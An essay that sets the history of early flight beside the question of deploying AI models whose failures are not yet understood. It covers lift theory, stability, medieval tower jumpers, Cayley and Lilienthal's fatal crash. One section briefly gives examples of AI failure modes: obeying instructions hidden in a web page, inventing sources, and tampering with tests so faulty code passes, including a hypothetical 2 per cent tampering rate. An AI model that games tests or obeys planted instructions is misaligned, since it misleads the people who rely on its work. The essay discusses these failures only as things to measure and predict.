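# Early flight before the theory of lift and stability, and the deployment of AI before its failures are understood

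## Lift, stability and control, and what it means to have a theory of them

People jumped from towers, glided from hillsides and flew under power before anyone could derive a wing's lift from the motion of the air or calculate whether a machine would right itself after a gust. Many broke bones and some died. Companies now release AI systems whose failures nobody can predict from theory, so people who think the releases are fine and people who think they are reckless may both be tempted to cite early flight as a precedent. Its usefulness as a precedent depends on what the early fliers knew and which gaps in their knowledge led to their injuries.

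### The forces on a wing

Air pushes on a moving wing all over its surface. Engineers add those pushes up into one force and split it into two parts, lift and drag. Lift acts at right angles to the oncoming air and holds the machine up. Drag acts in the direction the oncoming air is moving and slows the machine down. In level flight the lift equals the weight. A glider has no engine to overcome drag, so it flies slightly downhill, and part of its weight then acts along its path and pulls it forward.

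Lift depends heavily on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the oncoming air and a straight line from the wing's front edge to its rear edge. *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for pilots, plots this relation for one wing section. The wing gives the most lift for its drag at 6 degrees, and drag starts to climb steeply at 14. Lift rises with the angle up to 20 degrees and then drops quickly. This drop is a stall, in which the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface and drag keeps growing. A stall results from too large an angle, but slow flight often leads to one because a pilot who is losing speed has to raise the nose to keep the same lift.

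The lift equation puts these dependencies together:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,V^2\,S\,C_L$$

Here ρ is the density of the air (about 1.225 kg per cubic metre at sea level), V is the speed of the wing relative to the air, S is the wing's area, and C_L is the lift coefficient, a pure number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle of attack. Anyone can find the density, speed and area with simple instruments. The difficult part is the coefficient, which people could find only by measurement for most of the history of flight.

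Suppose a person and a pair of wings together have a mass of 90 kg, so that they weigh about 883 newtons. Give them 2 square metres of wing and a coefficient of 0.8. Lift equals weight at about 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. Nobody can run at that speed, and a falling body reaches it only after about 46 metres, even with no drag at all. The height has a simple formula, because gravity cancels out when one combines the lift equation with the law of free fall:

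$$h = \frac{m}{\rho\,S\,C_L}$$

Making the wing area seven times larger therefore cuts the height needed to a seventh. The gliders that the German engineer Otto Lilienthal flew in the 1890s had a wing area of about 14 square metres. With that area, the same 90 kg needs a speed of about 11 metres per second, which it reaches by falling 6 to 7 metres.

46 metres underestimates the height a jumper needs. Someone who has fallen that far is travelling straight down, so any lift at that moment points sideways. To bend the path towards level flight, the wings must produce lift greater than the person's weight, which takes more speed and more height.

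Wind helps, since only speed relative to the air counts. The English baronet George Cayley observed in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809) that it is "perfectly indifferent whether the wind blow against the plane" or the plane move against the air. In a headwind of 6 metres per second, a flier with 14 square metres of wing needs only about 5 metres per second over the ground, which a run down a slope can provide. A flier with 2 square metres would need a violent storm to get the same help.

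### Why enough lift does not make a machine safe

The lift equation treats the whole machine as a single point. A real machine can also rotate, which makes it dangerous even when it has adequate lift. Pilots distinguish pitch (nose up or down), roll (one wing up, the other down) and yaw (nose left or right). A free body turns about its centre of gravity, which the FAA's *Glossary* describes as the point at which an aeroplane would balance if one could suspend it there. Lift acts as though concentrated at another point, the centre of pressure. When this point moves away from the centre of gravity, the lift gains leverage and the machine starts to turn.

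A curved wing on its own is unstable in pitch over its normal range of angles, however much lift it produces, because its centre of pressure moves. As the angle of attack increases, the centre of pressure travels forward, and the lift then tends to raise the front edge further, which increases the angle again. A gust that tips the nose up can therefore start a motion that reinforces itself until the wing stalls.

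A rough calculation shows how quickly this becomes too much for a pilot who steers by weight shift, that is, by moving the body to move the centre of gravity. If the same 90 kg glider has a 70 kg pilot and a wing 2 metres deep from front to back, and the centre of pressure moves forward by a twentieth of that depth, 10 centimetres, the shift produces a turning force of about 88 newton-metres. To cancel it, the pilot has to swing about 13 centimetres forward before the angle grows any further. Lukasch (2003), in *From Lilienthal to the Wrights*, concludes that Lilienthal's greatest possible weight shift was too small for a glider of that size in dangerous situations. Lilienthal crashed and died in one such situation in 1896.

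Stability is an aircraft's tendency to return to its steady attitude after a gust without action by the pilot. The FAA handbook distinguishes the aircraft's first response from its behavior over time. An aircraft has static stability if it starts to move back towards its original attitude. Such an aircraft may still lack dynamic stability, overshooting by more with each swing. Control is separate from stability and is the pilot's means of changing or restoring the attitude. A very stable aircraft may respond too weakly when the pilot needs it to turn or level out. A pilot with strong controls can keep an unstable aircraft in the air, but this requires constant attention.

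Designers had a practical remedy for instability in pitch long before they had the mathematics. Cayley sketched an aeroplane with a horizontal tail in 1799, and the Frenchman Alphonse Pénaud later explained how such a tail steadies a machine. In modern terms, an aircraft is stable in pitch if its centre of gravity lies ahead of its neutral point, the point where the extra lift that the whole aircraft gains when its nose rises can be treated as acting. The extra lift then pushes up behind the centre of gravity and brings the nose back down. If the centre of gravity is behind the neutral point, the extra lift pushes the nose higher. According to Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, nobody had this argument until the English aerodynamicist Gates introduced the neutral point in the late 1930s.

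Culick, an engineer who worked on a replica of the Wrights' 1903 aeroplane, also identifies what was missing from the pioneers' calculations. In a steady glide, the forces along the path must balance, the forces across it must balance, and the turning forces about the centre of gravity must add up to zero. These three conditions determine the glider's speed, its angle of attack and the slope of its path. The pioneers had an intuition for the third condition, roughly that of someone balancing a lever, but none of them wrote it down as an equation, so they had two equations for three unknowns. Octave Chanute, the American engineer who collected and published much of what people then knew about flying machines, assumed the speed and solved for the other two. Culick infers that the Wright brothers did the same for their first gliders, though they left no notes of the calculation.

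So a careful designer in 1900 could work out that a wing was large enough but had no way to calculate the angle at which the glider would settle. Even the full set of three equations is not enough to determine whether it would stay at that angle, because a glider can be balanced but unstable, like a pencil on its point.

### Trial, measured rules and theory

To describe the pioneers as flying "without theory" runs together several very different states of knowledge.

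The poorest of them is trial without measurement. Someone builds a pair of wings and jumps. If the jump goes badly, the next person knows only that those wings failed from that height on that day. Nobody can tell whether the wings were too small, too flat or too far forward, or how much larger they would have to be.

A measured rule is a regularity found by experiment that predicts results within the range tested without explaining them. Cayley's work is an early and very clean example. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission dates the start of his experiments with a whirling arm to 1804. Benjamin Robins had invented the device in 1742 to carry a test surface in a circle so that it meets the air at a steady speed. Cayley mounted a plate one foot square on an arm about five feet long, drove it with falling weights, and timed it with a stopwatch over 600 feet of travel. The air resisted the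 plate with a force of 4 ounces at 11.5 feet per second and 8 ounces at 17.2. If resistance grows as the square of speed, it would reach one pound at 23.1 feet per second according to the first result and at 24.3 according to the second. Cayley used 23.6 feet per second, a small extrapolation because the apparatus was too delicate to test that speed directly.

A wing meets the air at a shallow angle. The theory available to Cayley held that the force on a surface varies as the square of the sine of that angle, which at 6 degrees gives about 1 per cent of the force on the same surface held square to the stream. Experiments by the French Academy had found 40 per cent. The theory made flight look hopeless, because a designer who trusted it would have asked for wings more than thirty times too large. Cayley called it "of no use in this case" and relied instead on the measurements and on observations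 of rooks, which carry about a pound on each square foot of wing and skim at about 34.5 feet per second. He concluded that each square foot of curved wing, at 6 degrees and about 35 feet per second, supports one pound, so a man and machine weighing 200 pounds need 200 square feet.

That rule is still fairly accurate. In modern terms, it gives a lift coefficient of about 0.7, close to the 0.8 in the example above. Cayley also guessed that curved wings do better than flat ones because the stream of air divides at the front edge and leaves a slight vacuum behind the point where it parts. He added that "this may or may not be the true theory," but his method for sizing the wing did not depend on it.

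Lilienthal greatly extended this kind of knowledge. He and his brother Gustav measured the forces on model wings in two main campaigns, in 1874 and 1888, and he published the results in 1889 in a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. Culick credits him with the first systematic figures for lift and drag on a variety of wing sections. Lilienthal separated the two forces and plotted them together in what engineers still call a polar diagram, which shows a designer how much drag comes with each amount of lift. But the tables don't cover wings with a deeper curve or a different outline than the ones Lilienthal tested, so a designer who wants such a wing has to hope that it resembles the old ones in whatever respect matters.

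A theory here means an account of causes that predicts behaviour in conditions not yet tried. The sine-squared law was intended as such a theory, but its predictions were wrong. Cayley was right to use a good table instead.

### The theory of lift, from 1902 to 1919

The theory that eventually worked starts from circulation. Draw a closed loop around a slice of the wing and add up, all the way round, the part of the air's velocity that runs along the loop. When the air above the wing moves faster than the air below, the total is not zero, and that total is the circulation, Γ. For each metre of wing, in air of density ρ arriving at speed U, the Kutta–Joukowski relation gives the lift:

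$$L = \rho\,U\,\Gamma$$

Salmon (2026), in *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier*, gives the usual sequence. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester had the idea of circulation in the 1890s but published it only in 1907. The German mathematician Martin Kutta put it into mathematical form in 1902, and the Russian Nikolai Joukowski (also spelled Zhukovsky) did so in 1906, so the theory was in place three years after the Wrights' first powered flight.

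Taha (2026), in *A Response to "Application of Gauss's Principle to the Classical Airfoil Lift Problem"*, describes the obstacle that Kutta faced. For a steady flow without friction, the equations of motion permit infinitely many flows past the same wing, one for each value of the circulation, and they don't determine which value is correct. Without that value, the lift can't be calculated. Kutta resolved this by considering the wing's sharp rear edge. At all but one value of the circulation, the air would have to round that edge at infinite speed. At the remaining value, it leaves the edge smoothly, and Kutta assumed that this was the real flow. Lilienthal had already stressed, from experiment, that air should leave the rear of a good wing smoothly, and Culick notes that this observation contributed to Kutta's first paper.

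A flat plate tilted to the stream has a sharp front edge as well as a sharp rear one, and no single value of the circulation keeps the calculated air speed finite at both. This bothered Kutta so much that the 1902 paper left out the tilted plate and treated only a wing curved like the arc of a circle, at zero angle of attack. The full analysis appeared nearly eight years later and included more than ten pages on the effect of rounding the front edge. The principle behind the theory of lift therefore dates from 1902, though some of the theory's content came later.

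With the theory, unlike a table, one can calculate the lift coefficient from the wing's shape. For a thin flat wing at a small angle α, measured in radians, the theory gives a lift coefficient of 2πα. The value of 0.8 in the worked example therefore corresponds to an angle of about 7 degrees, with no need for measurements on a whirling arm. The calculation also works for curved sections that nobody has built.

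These results are for a wing of unlimited span. Lanchester and Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer at Göttingen, extended them to real wings, on which each slice follows Kutta's theory but at a smaller effective angle of attack. Prandtl published his version in 1918 and 1919. Designers can use it to calculate the drag that comes with lift and to shape the wing to reduce that drag.

The theory still applies only under narrow conditions, which Taha lists as steady flow, streamlined bodies, small angles of attack and a perfectly sharp rear edge. No real wing has such an edge. Measured lift is often less than 10 per cent below the prediction, but in computer simulations of one of Joukowski's own wing shapes, a slightly rounded rear edge reduced lift by about 30 per cent at an angle of attack of only 2 degrees.

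The theory does not cover stalls, because in a stall the air no longer follows the wing's surface. Prandtl explained in 1904 that friction matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the wing, the boundary layer, and that the wing stalls when this layer separates from the surface. Salmon calls this the first theoretical explanation of the stall. It explained why wings stall but did not give engineers a way to calculate the stalling angle of a particular wing. Stability needed its own mathematics, and G. H. Bryan and W. E. Williams published the first correct analysis of it in 1904.

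Researchers also disagree about whether circulation explains lift. *On the Origins and Relevance of the Equal Transit Time Fallacy* (2021) treats circulation as an effect of the flow, not its cause. In that paper's view, circulation gives the correct lift but doesn't show why that amount of circulation should exist. Taha partly disagrees. He argues that circulating flows follow directly from the equations for steady motion and don't have to be added by hand, but he accepts that friction may be needed to start the circulation and that Kutta's condition does not follow from first principles. So the causal half of the definition of a theory is open to dispute even in the textbook case. The predictive half, which is the half that matters to someone about to fly off a hill, is much more secure.

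### Frontier models, deployment and failure modes

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, rather than from responses written by hand. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Deployment means putting a model to real use, including inside the company that built it. A company that lets a model write its software or run its experiments has deployed that model, even if no customer has ever seen it, and the model can do damage inside the company.

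A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong. An aircraft can stall, or one of its spars can break. A language model can invent a source, obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page, or rewrite the tests for its code so that faulty code passes. It makes sense to treat these failures separately because they probably have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

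People can know about a failure mode in the same ways that they once knew about wings. A company may release a model and let its users discover the failures. This is called iterative deployment if the company releases in steps and uses what goes wrong to make the next system safer. The company may instead measure failures before release, in a pre-deployment evaluation. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 programming tasks and it tampers with the tests in 20 of them. They now have a measured rule that this model tampers in about 2 per cent of tasks of this kind. The rule is useful, as Lilienthal's tables were, but it gives them no firm basis for estimating the rate when the tasks last a week instead of an hour, when the task contains signs that nobody will check the work, or when the company has trained a successor by a different method.

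A theory of the same failure would predict, from how the model was built and trained, under what conditions it tampers and roughly how often. It would have to be right about some condition that nobody had tried, preferably in a model that nobody had yet trained. Its assumptions would also have to be explicit enough for an engineer to see where to stop relying on it. It would not need to cover every failure, or even every case of this one, since circulation theory left out the stall and was still a theory. An explanation produced after a model has misbehaved does not meet this standard, however plausible. It is closer to Cayley's explanation of lift by a vacuum behind the front edge, which may have been true but could not be used to size a wing.

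## Jumps and glides before 1890

Nearly everyone who tried wings before Cayley worked by trial without measurement. The evidence about them consists of scattered stories in chronicles, poems and town histories, often written long after the event. In *A Directory of Heavier-than-Air Flying Machines in Western Europe*, the aviation historian Clive Hart (1985) reviewed these stories and listed 52 machines that people reportedly built and tested up to 1783, the year of the Montgolfier brothers' balloon. He deliberately kept the list broad, leaving out machines he knew to be imaginary but including some that he suspected had never existed. He set aside three more cases because he could not confirm them in primary sources, and rejected another five.

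### What happened to the jumpers

Six of the 52 entries concern models that carried nobody, such as a wooden dove and an iron fly, and the other 46 concern machines meant for a person. The table counts each entry once, under the worst outcome Hart gives for the flier, even if the entry covers several flights. A reported flight with no mention of a crash counts as a claimed safe landing, except for that of Abbas ibn Firnas of Córdoba. Hart gives only a distance for him, but the table counts him as injured because he hurt his back, according to the medieval accounts of his flight.

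| Outcome | Entries | Legendary or doubtful entries among them |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 9 | King Bladud (legendary); a Frenchman in London (possibly fictional); Bernouin (accounts conflict); Allard (tradition only) |
| Injured | 9 | A Norman labourer (probably fictional) |
| Fell or failed to fly, no injury recorded | 9 | None |
| Claimed safe landing | 6 | A boy in an English barn (perhaps apocryphal) |
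| Trial never made, or probably never made | 6 | Illing (possibly fictional) |
| Outcome unknown | 7 | Wings at St Mark's, Venice (probably imaginary); Leonardo da Vinci (may never have flown) |

That leaves 33 trials with a known outcome, of which 18 (55 per cent) ended in death or injury. Without the six doubtful trials, the figure is 13 of 27, or 48 per cent. It is not always clear who was injured. Pierre Desforges, a canon at Étampes, fell about 100 feet from a tower in 1772 in a wickerwork gondola with flapping wings, and he counts as uninjured only because Hart mentions no injury.

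The causes of the failures are more informative than the totals. Many jumpers dropped because their wings were too small for the speed they could reach. Shortly after the year 1000, Al-Djawhari jumped from the top of a mosque in Nishapur in wooden wings and died. In 1162 a Turk at Constantinople jumped from a tower in a huge pleated white garment, hoping it would carry him a furlong, and landed at the tower's foot. Other jumpers had trouble with their equipment. A spring broke on Denis Bolori at Troyes in 1536, and a wing mechanism failed on an old church cantor in Nuremberg, who broke his arms and legs. João Torto jumped from the cathedral tower at Viseu in Portugal in 1540 wearing a helmet shaped like an eagle's head. It slipped over his eyes, he hit a roof, and he died a few days later. Cayley's measured rule for sizing a wing would have shown the jumpers who dropped that their wings were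 too small, but no theory of flight would have prevented Torto's accident.

### How far the stories can be trusted

In the interview *Through the Vaste Spaces of the Aire* (Kastner, Najafi and Hart, 2003), Hart says that some of the people in these stories probably did make a short hop, and he describes broken legs as "absolutely the norm". That seems right for the modest stories, because small wings would produce a short, steep glide with a hard landing.

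The accounts of long flights are harder to believe. Bolori supposedly travelled two or three kilometres before the spring broke, according to a book printed 276 years later, in 1812. Hezârfen Ahmed Çelebi supposedly flew several kilometres in about 1650, from the Galata Tower in Istanbul to a marketplace across the water. Even from 100 metres up, a flight of 3 kilometres requires 30 metres of forward travel for every metre of descent. Good modern hang gliders manage about 15 metres per metre of descent, and human muscle could not have made up the difference.

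People also turn other events into flights when they retell them. One case Hart rejected is that of Robert Cadman, a showman who died at Shrewsbury in 1740 while sliding down a rope from a church spire. The rope broke because someone had overtightened it. The inscription on the church wall reads as though he had been trying to fly, so a careless compiler would have counted his death as a failed flight.

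A larger problem for any count is that writers favoured dramatic events. A chronicler had little reason to mention a man who jumped off a barn in cloth wings and only bruised his knees. Suppose that people made 100 trials and that 10 ended in death or serious injury. If writers recorded half of those 10 but only one in twenty of the harmless trials, accounts of about 5 bad outcomes and 4 or 5 harmless ones would survive. The apparent rate of harm would be about 53 per cent, close to the 55 per cent in Hart's directory, even though the true rate was 10 per cent. Nobody knows the real recording rates, and some distortions run the other way, since inventors boasted and the deaths of obscure people went unrecorded. The rate in the directory therefore describes the surviving stories and is a poor estimate of the danger of jumping.

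Hart's geographical limits also exclude tower jumps in China. In *Yes, It's Even More on Ibn Firnas' Attempt to Fly*, Colavito points to an eleventh-century Chinese text that describes how the emperor Gao Yang forced prisoners to jump off a tower with kites in 559. One of them, Yuan Huangtou, reportedly survived, but the authorities later executed him.

### Eilmer and Ibn Firnas

The best-documented early glide is that of Eilmer, a monk of Malmesbury Abbey in the west of England. All the evidence comes from William of Malmesbury, a monk of the same abbey, who wrote his history of the English kings in about 1125. William mentions the flight only in passing, to explain who Eilmer was, while describing how the comet of 1066 terrified the aged monk and made him predict the country's ruin.

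William writes that Eilmer, in his youth, believed the fable of Daedalus was true. He fastened wings to his hands and feet by a method William did not know, caught the breeze at the top of a tower, and flew for more than a furlong (about 200 metres). Then he fell, broke both legs, and was lame for the rest of his life. William blames the fall on the violent wind, the swirling air and Eilmer's sudden awareness of how rash he had been, but Eilmer used to say that he fell because he had forgotten to give himself a tail.

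William had probably spoken to people who knew Eilmer as an old man, so the evidence for his flight is much better than most of the evidence for other jumpers. The distance isn't absurd, because the ground drops steeply to the south-west of the abbey. If the tower and the slope together gave Eilmer 50 metres of height, he needed to travel only 4 metres forward for each metre of descent.

The engineer John Lienhard, in *The Flying Monk*, argues that the missing tail makes the story more credible, because a glider without one would indeed lack stability, and a monk inventing an excuse would have been unlikely to think of it. But the missing tail is an incomplete explanation for the crash. If Eilmer's wings had an area of 5 square metres and he and they had a combined mass of 90 kg, the lift equation, with a coefficient of 0.8, gives a gliding speed of about 19 metres per second, close to 70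 km/h. At that speed he could well have broken his legs even in a steady landing. A tail would also have had to be the right size and in the right place, and Eilmer never tested one.

Historians have usually put the flight between 1000 and 1010. They rely on Eilmer's remark in 1066 that he had seen the comet long before, and they take the earlier sighting to be Halley's Comet in 989. Portegies Zwart and Lewis accept that identification in research publicised by Leiden University (2026). James Aitcheson of the University of Leicester disputes it in *The Date of Eilmer of Malmesbury's Flight* (2026). Another bright comet appeared over Britain in 1018, and Aitcheson doubts that people of the time could tell one comet from another. If Eilmer remembered the comet of 1018, he may have been born around 1000 or later, and he could have jumped between the 1020s and the early 1040s. Aitcheson does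 not offer a definite new date. A later flight would slightly strengthen William's testimony, since he would have been writing about 85 to 105 years after it instead of about 120.

A missing tail also appears in the story of Ibn Firnas, a poet and maker of scientific instruments who reportedly flew near Córdoba in about 875. For a long time historians had only a version by al-Maqqari, who died in 1632. Lynn White, the American historian of technology who studied both fliers in 1961, considered such a late source unsatisfactory. He accepted the flight anyway, partly because al-Maqqari quotes a verse by a contemporary of Ibn Firnas that seems to refer to it. The verse's author, a court poet, disliked Ibn Firnas and had no reason to flatter him.

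Scholars have since found an older account in the chronicle of Ibn Hayyan, an eleventh-century historian of Córdoba. They discovered the manuscript in the 1930s, lost track of it for decades, and found it again in the 1990s, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Flight of fancy*. *El vuelo de Abbas ibn Firnás* (Clavero Mañueco, 2026) quotes a Spanish translation in which Ibn Firnas dressed in feathers over strips of silk, rose into the air and glided until he fell a considerable distance away. Ibn Hayyan adds that he hurt his tailbone. Al-Maqqari says instead that he landed back where he started, but both writers say he had not taken account of how birds use their tails when they land.

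Ibn Firnas wanted a tail to land on, but Eilmer's glider needed one for a different purpose. In William's account, Eilmer did not explain what his tail would have done, and modern readers have supplied the aerodynamic explanation. According to Hart, in Kastner and colleagues, people before modern times always misunderstood the tail and usually took it for a rudder.

The shared detail may also mean that one story influenced the other. Lienhard suggests that returning crusaders told Eilmer about Ibn Firnas, but the crusades began in 1095, when Eilmer would have been very old or dead. Returning crusaders could still have influenced the account William heard, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

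Scholars still argue about whether Ibn Firnas flew. The historian Sonja Brentjes objects that a human body is too heavy for eagle feathers without a proper supporting structure. Colavito replies that al-Maqqari does not describe the wings and that Lilienthal later glided on what looked from a distance like wings strapped to a man. Colavito is right that physics doesn't rule the story out, but physics doesn't confirm it either. The art historian Glaire Anderson, who worked on a new English translation of the older account, reads it as a glide on fixed wings. At UNC-Chapel Hill, she and her colleagues tested a small model in a water tunnel, but they had no picture of the original and relied on a costume designer's interpretation. In Oxford University Press' *From Abbas Ibn Firnas to Assassin's Creed*, she writes that Ibn Firnas "may have" carried out the experiment.

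Some modern retellings add a second flyer. In the University of Houston's *Legend and Flight*, Lienhard says that an inventor called Armen Firman flew a canvas glider safely from a tower in Córdoba in 852, shortly before Ibn Firnas crashed. Detailed studies of Ibn Firnas do not mention him, and the name is probably a Latin form of Ibn Firnas's own. If so, later writers added the safe flight to the story of the crash, which is itself doubtful.

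### Jumpers who limited the risk

A few people tried to make failure less dangerous. Giovanni Battista Danti of Perugia, who built feathered wings on a structure of iron bars, made his first flights over Lake Trasimeno in the late 1490s. Falling into water is safer than falling onto a paved square, and a flier who survives a bad attempt can change something and try again. Danti then flew from a tower across the city square and crashed onto the roof of a church. He could not have learned over the lake how the wings would behave in the disturbed air around buildings, or how to steer between them. The source for all this is a book from 1652, so nobody knows what he did learn there.

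In about 1650, Salomon Idler, a cobbler in Augsburg, wanted to jump from a tower in wings of iron and feathers. People talked him out of it, so he jumped from a low roof towards a bridge covered with mattresses. He broke the bridge and killed some hens nesting under it, and later he chopped the wings to pieces. This may be the most successful test in Hart's directory, because it showed Idler that his wings did not work, it did little damage, and he acted on the result.

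Adriaen Baartjens, a seventeenth-century Dutchman, reportedly flew from the highest tower in Rotterdam without a safety line. About a year later he flew from a tower in The Hague with a line attached, then crashed and broke an arm on a further flight without it. Hart gives no source for this account. A safety line can catch a falling man, but it may also hold up a machine that would otherwise tip over, so a good flight with a line is weak evidence that the machine will fly well without one.

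A safe first flight was little evidence that the next would be safe. A Frenchman, who may not have existed, is said to have come down unhurt from the roof of St Paul's in London wearing leather wings, then tried again and broken his neck when a hinge failed.

### Why eight centuries taught so little

The last famous tower jump, at Ulm in 1811, came eight hundred years after the usual date for Eilmer's glide, but the later jumpers knew hardly more than Eilmer had. Most of them tried only once. A bad fall killed or crippled the only person who knew how the wings had felt in the air, and a harmless but public failure made him a joke. Hart says in Kastner and colleagues that people usually explained the injuries as God's punishment for getting above one's station. Anyone who believed this had no reason to look for a fault in the wings.

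The jumpers also made the mistake of copying birds' flapping, for which human muscles are far too weak. Hart finds almost no evidence that anyone tried a glider with fixed wings, though Ibn Firnas would be an exception under Anderson's reading. As late as 1781 the Frenchman Jean-Pierre Blanchard was building machines with four beating wings, and he gave them up only when he turned to balloons.

Above all, the builders left almost no measurements. Of the 46 entries for machines meant to carry a person, Hart can give a wing area for only one, Carl Friedrich Meerwein's design of 1781, which was probably never tested. It had 111 square feet of wing and weighed 56 pounds. By Cayley's rule that a wing supports one pound per square foot at 35 feet per second, the machine would have needed about 48 feet per second (52 km/h) to stay up with a 150-pound pilot. If Eilmer or Danti had recorded the area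 and weight of their wings, a later builder could have made the same calculation and learned something from a flight that ended in a broken leg.

Chroniclers and scholars retold the story of Eilmer's flight for centuries, and a copying error turned him into "Oliver", but none of them could pass on the size of his wings because William had never known it. The clearest case in the directory of one jumper improving on another's design is Baartjens, who reportedly took the London Frenchman's wings and added eagle feathers and a tail. However, one of the two men has no source, and the other may be fictional.

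The tower jumpers are a poor precedent for arguments for or against iterative deployment, because they took the risk without collecting the information that is supposed to justify it. An AI company can log a model's failures and compare one version with the next.

### Berblinger and Cayley

Albrecht Berblinger, a tailor in Ulm, was more careful than most. He had invented a jointed artificial leg, and he spent years working on his glider and watching how owls flew. The guild fined him for working outside his trade. In May 1811 he jumped from a scaffold on the city wall and tried to cross the Danube before a crowd that included members of Württemberg's royal family. He fell into the river and fishermen pulled him out, but the ridicule ruined his business.

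According to local tradition, Berblinger had glided successfully from a hillside beforehand. If that is true, his glider may have been sound and the test site unsuitable. Wind blowing against a slope rises and helps hold a glider up, while the air above a cold river tends to sink. Berblinger had no measurements to show how much of his lift came from the wings and how much from the rising air, so he could not have known how well he would glide over the river.

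Cayley, working in Yorkshire in the same years, took nearly the opposite approach. He already had his rule for wing area, and he built unmanned gliders before manned ones. *On Aerial Navigation* describes a machine with 300 square feet of surface that sailed steadily downhill on its own. When someone ran forward with it into a gentle breeze, it often lifted the runner for several yards, never more than a short drop from the ground. This fits his rule, by which a wing of that size needs an airspeed of about 29 feet per second (9 metres per second) to carry a total weight of 200 pounds. A runner moving at 6 metres per second can reach that airspeed against a breeze of 3 metres per second.

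Forty years later Cayley tried larger machines with passengers. In about 1849 one carried a boy of around ten a few yards down a slope. In 1853 another carried a grown man, by most accounts his coachman, across a small valley at Brompton. Cayley, then 79, did not fly in it. The coachman landed hard but walked away, and supposedly gave notice because he had been hired to drive and not to fly. That last detail is the least secure part of the record, since it comes from Cayley's granddaughter, who watched as a child and told the story long afterwards. Cayley had published a design for a man-carrying glider, with its dimensions and an adjustable tail, in *Mechanics' Magazine* in 1852. The people who built gliders over the next forty years seem to have made almost no use of it.

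## How practised fliers died from 1896 to 1909, and whether theory would have saved them

Unlike the tower jumpers, Otto Lilienthal had rules for sizing a wing that were based on measurements. He built gliders large enough to carry him and made about 2,000 glides before one killed him in August 1896. His death and those of four people who flew after him, over the next thirteen years, are therefore much better tests of the claim that early fliers got hurt because no theory of flight existed.

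| Who died | What people already knew | What failed | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto Lilienthal, August 1896 | The lift of his wings; how a tail steadies pitch | Rising air lifted the nose, the wing stalled, and shifting his weight did not correct it | Control and weather |
| Percy Pilcher, October 1899 | How to brace wings like a bridge | The glider's tail broke | Structure |
| Thomas Selfridge, September 1908 | How to fly and steer with an engine | A propeller split and disabled the rudder | Structure |
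| Eugène Lefebvre, September 1909 | The same, and the first stability calculations | The aeroplane dived from a low height, for uncertain reasons | Possibly stability, control or practice |
| Ferdinand Ferber, September 1909 | The same | The aeroplane ran into a ditch and overturned | Practice near the ground |

The table is incomplete. It omits Daniel Maloney, who died in July 1905, and Antonio Fernández, who died in December 1909. Both are listed in *William R. Badger*, an encyclopedia entry on a later victim.

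### Five hours of practice

Lilienthal hung by his arms in a frame between the wings and steered by swinging his legs. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright (1901) praises Lilienthal's skill but estimates that he spent only about five hours in the air in five years. That comes to nine seconds per glide. Wright adds that nobody would think it safe to cycle through a crowded city street after five hours of practice in bits that short.

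On 2 August 1896, a week before Lilienthal's fatal flight, the American physicist Robert Wood watched him fly a biplane glider in the hills north-west of Berlin. A gust seemed to get under the left wing, and the glider tipped so far that Wood could see the top of it. Lilienthal levelled it with a powerful throw of his legs and landed breathless. Wood writes in *Lilienthal's Last Flights* that Lilienthal admitted he had thought for a moment that he would die, then said, "I learn something new each time." He had learned about roll that day, but on the fatal flight the glider's nose rose.

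Sunday 9 August was mild and sunny, and in the early afternoon a thermal, a mass of warm air rising from the heated ground, caught Lilienthal's monoplane. According to the Stölln museum's account, *Lilienthal's Crash and Death*, he tried to regain control by shifting his body, but the glider stopped in the air, stalled and hit the ground nose first. Historic Wings (2012) puts his height at about 15 metres, too low for a recovery, and a rough calculation supports this. The glider flew best at about 14 metres per second, and even with no drag it would have had to fall 10 metres from a standstill to regain that speed. Lilienthal would then have had about 5 metres left to pull out of the dive.

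Lilienthal died the day after his crash. The official cause was a broken neck, but Harsch, Bardrum and Illig think a head injury is more likely (*Lilienthal's fatal glider crash in 1896*, 2008). If they are right, a padded helmet might have helped him.

### The replica tests of 2016

In 2016 the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a full-size replica of the type of monoplane in which Lilienthal crashed. The Otto Lilienthal Museum in Anklam had built it from his plans, and it weighed 20 kg and had a wingspan of 6.7 metres. Engineers measured the forces on it in a Dutch wind tunnel, in winds of up to 36 km/h. Then, at Göttingen, Christian Schnepf, who weighs 89 kg and has a build similar to Lilienthal's, climbed into the frame and copied Lilienthal's leg movements (DLR, 2016). His colleagues measured how far the centre of gravity moved when he held his legs back, held them forward or crouched.

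Andreas Dillmann, who led the work, put the two sets of measurements together. For each posture they give the angle of attack at which the turning forces balance, and they show whether the glider would return to that angle after a small disturbance. The slides by Dillmann, in *Zur Aerodynamik des Lilienthal-Gleiters*, give these results:

- The best glide came at an angle of attack of 2 degrees, with 3.6 metres of forward travel for each metre of descent.
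- Lift reached its maximum at about 16 degrees.
- Up to about 16 degrees, the glider tended to return to its steady angle without help from the pilot.
- Above that angle it lost its stability. It would rear up, lose speed and stall.

Dillmann concludes that Lilienthal's glider was stable about all three axes and had no design fault, but was safe only in calm air because the pilot could do so little to correct it. DLR (2016) attributes the crash to probable pilot error. Dillmann identifies the error as the decision to fly among thermals that day. In the Helmholtz Association's *You can sense that the glider is really alive*, he says that Lilienthal reacted correctly once the rising air had struck, because witnesses saw him thrust his legs and upper body forward to bring the nose down.

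The evidence leaves some doubt about the finding of stability. The distance and speed fit the historical reports, though less closely than DLR suggests. Lilienthal's longest glides covered about 250 metres from a hill 70 metres high, which gives a ratio of 3.6, but wind and air rising up the slope would have changed that distance. He also reported hovering over one spot in a wind of 10 metres per second. This matches Dillmann's figure of 14 metres per second only after correcting for Lilienthal's homemade wind gauge, which read too low. The 2016 tunnel runs stopped at 10 metres per second, so the result for the normal flying speed is an extrapolation.

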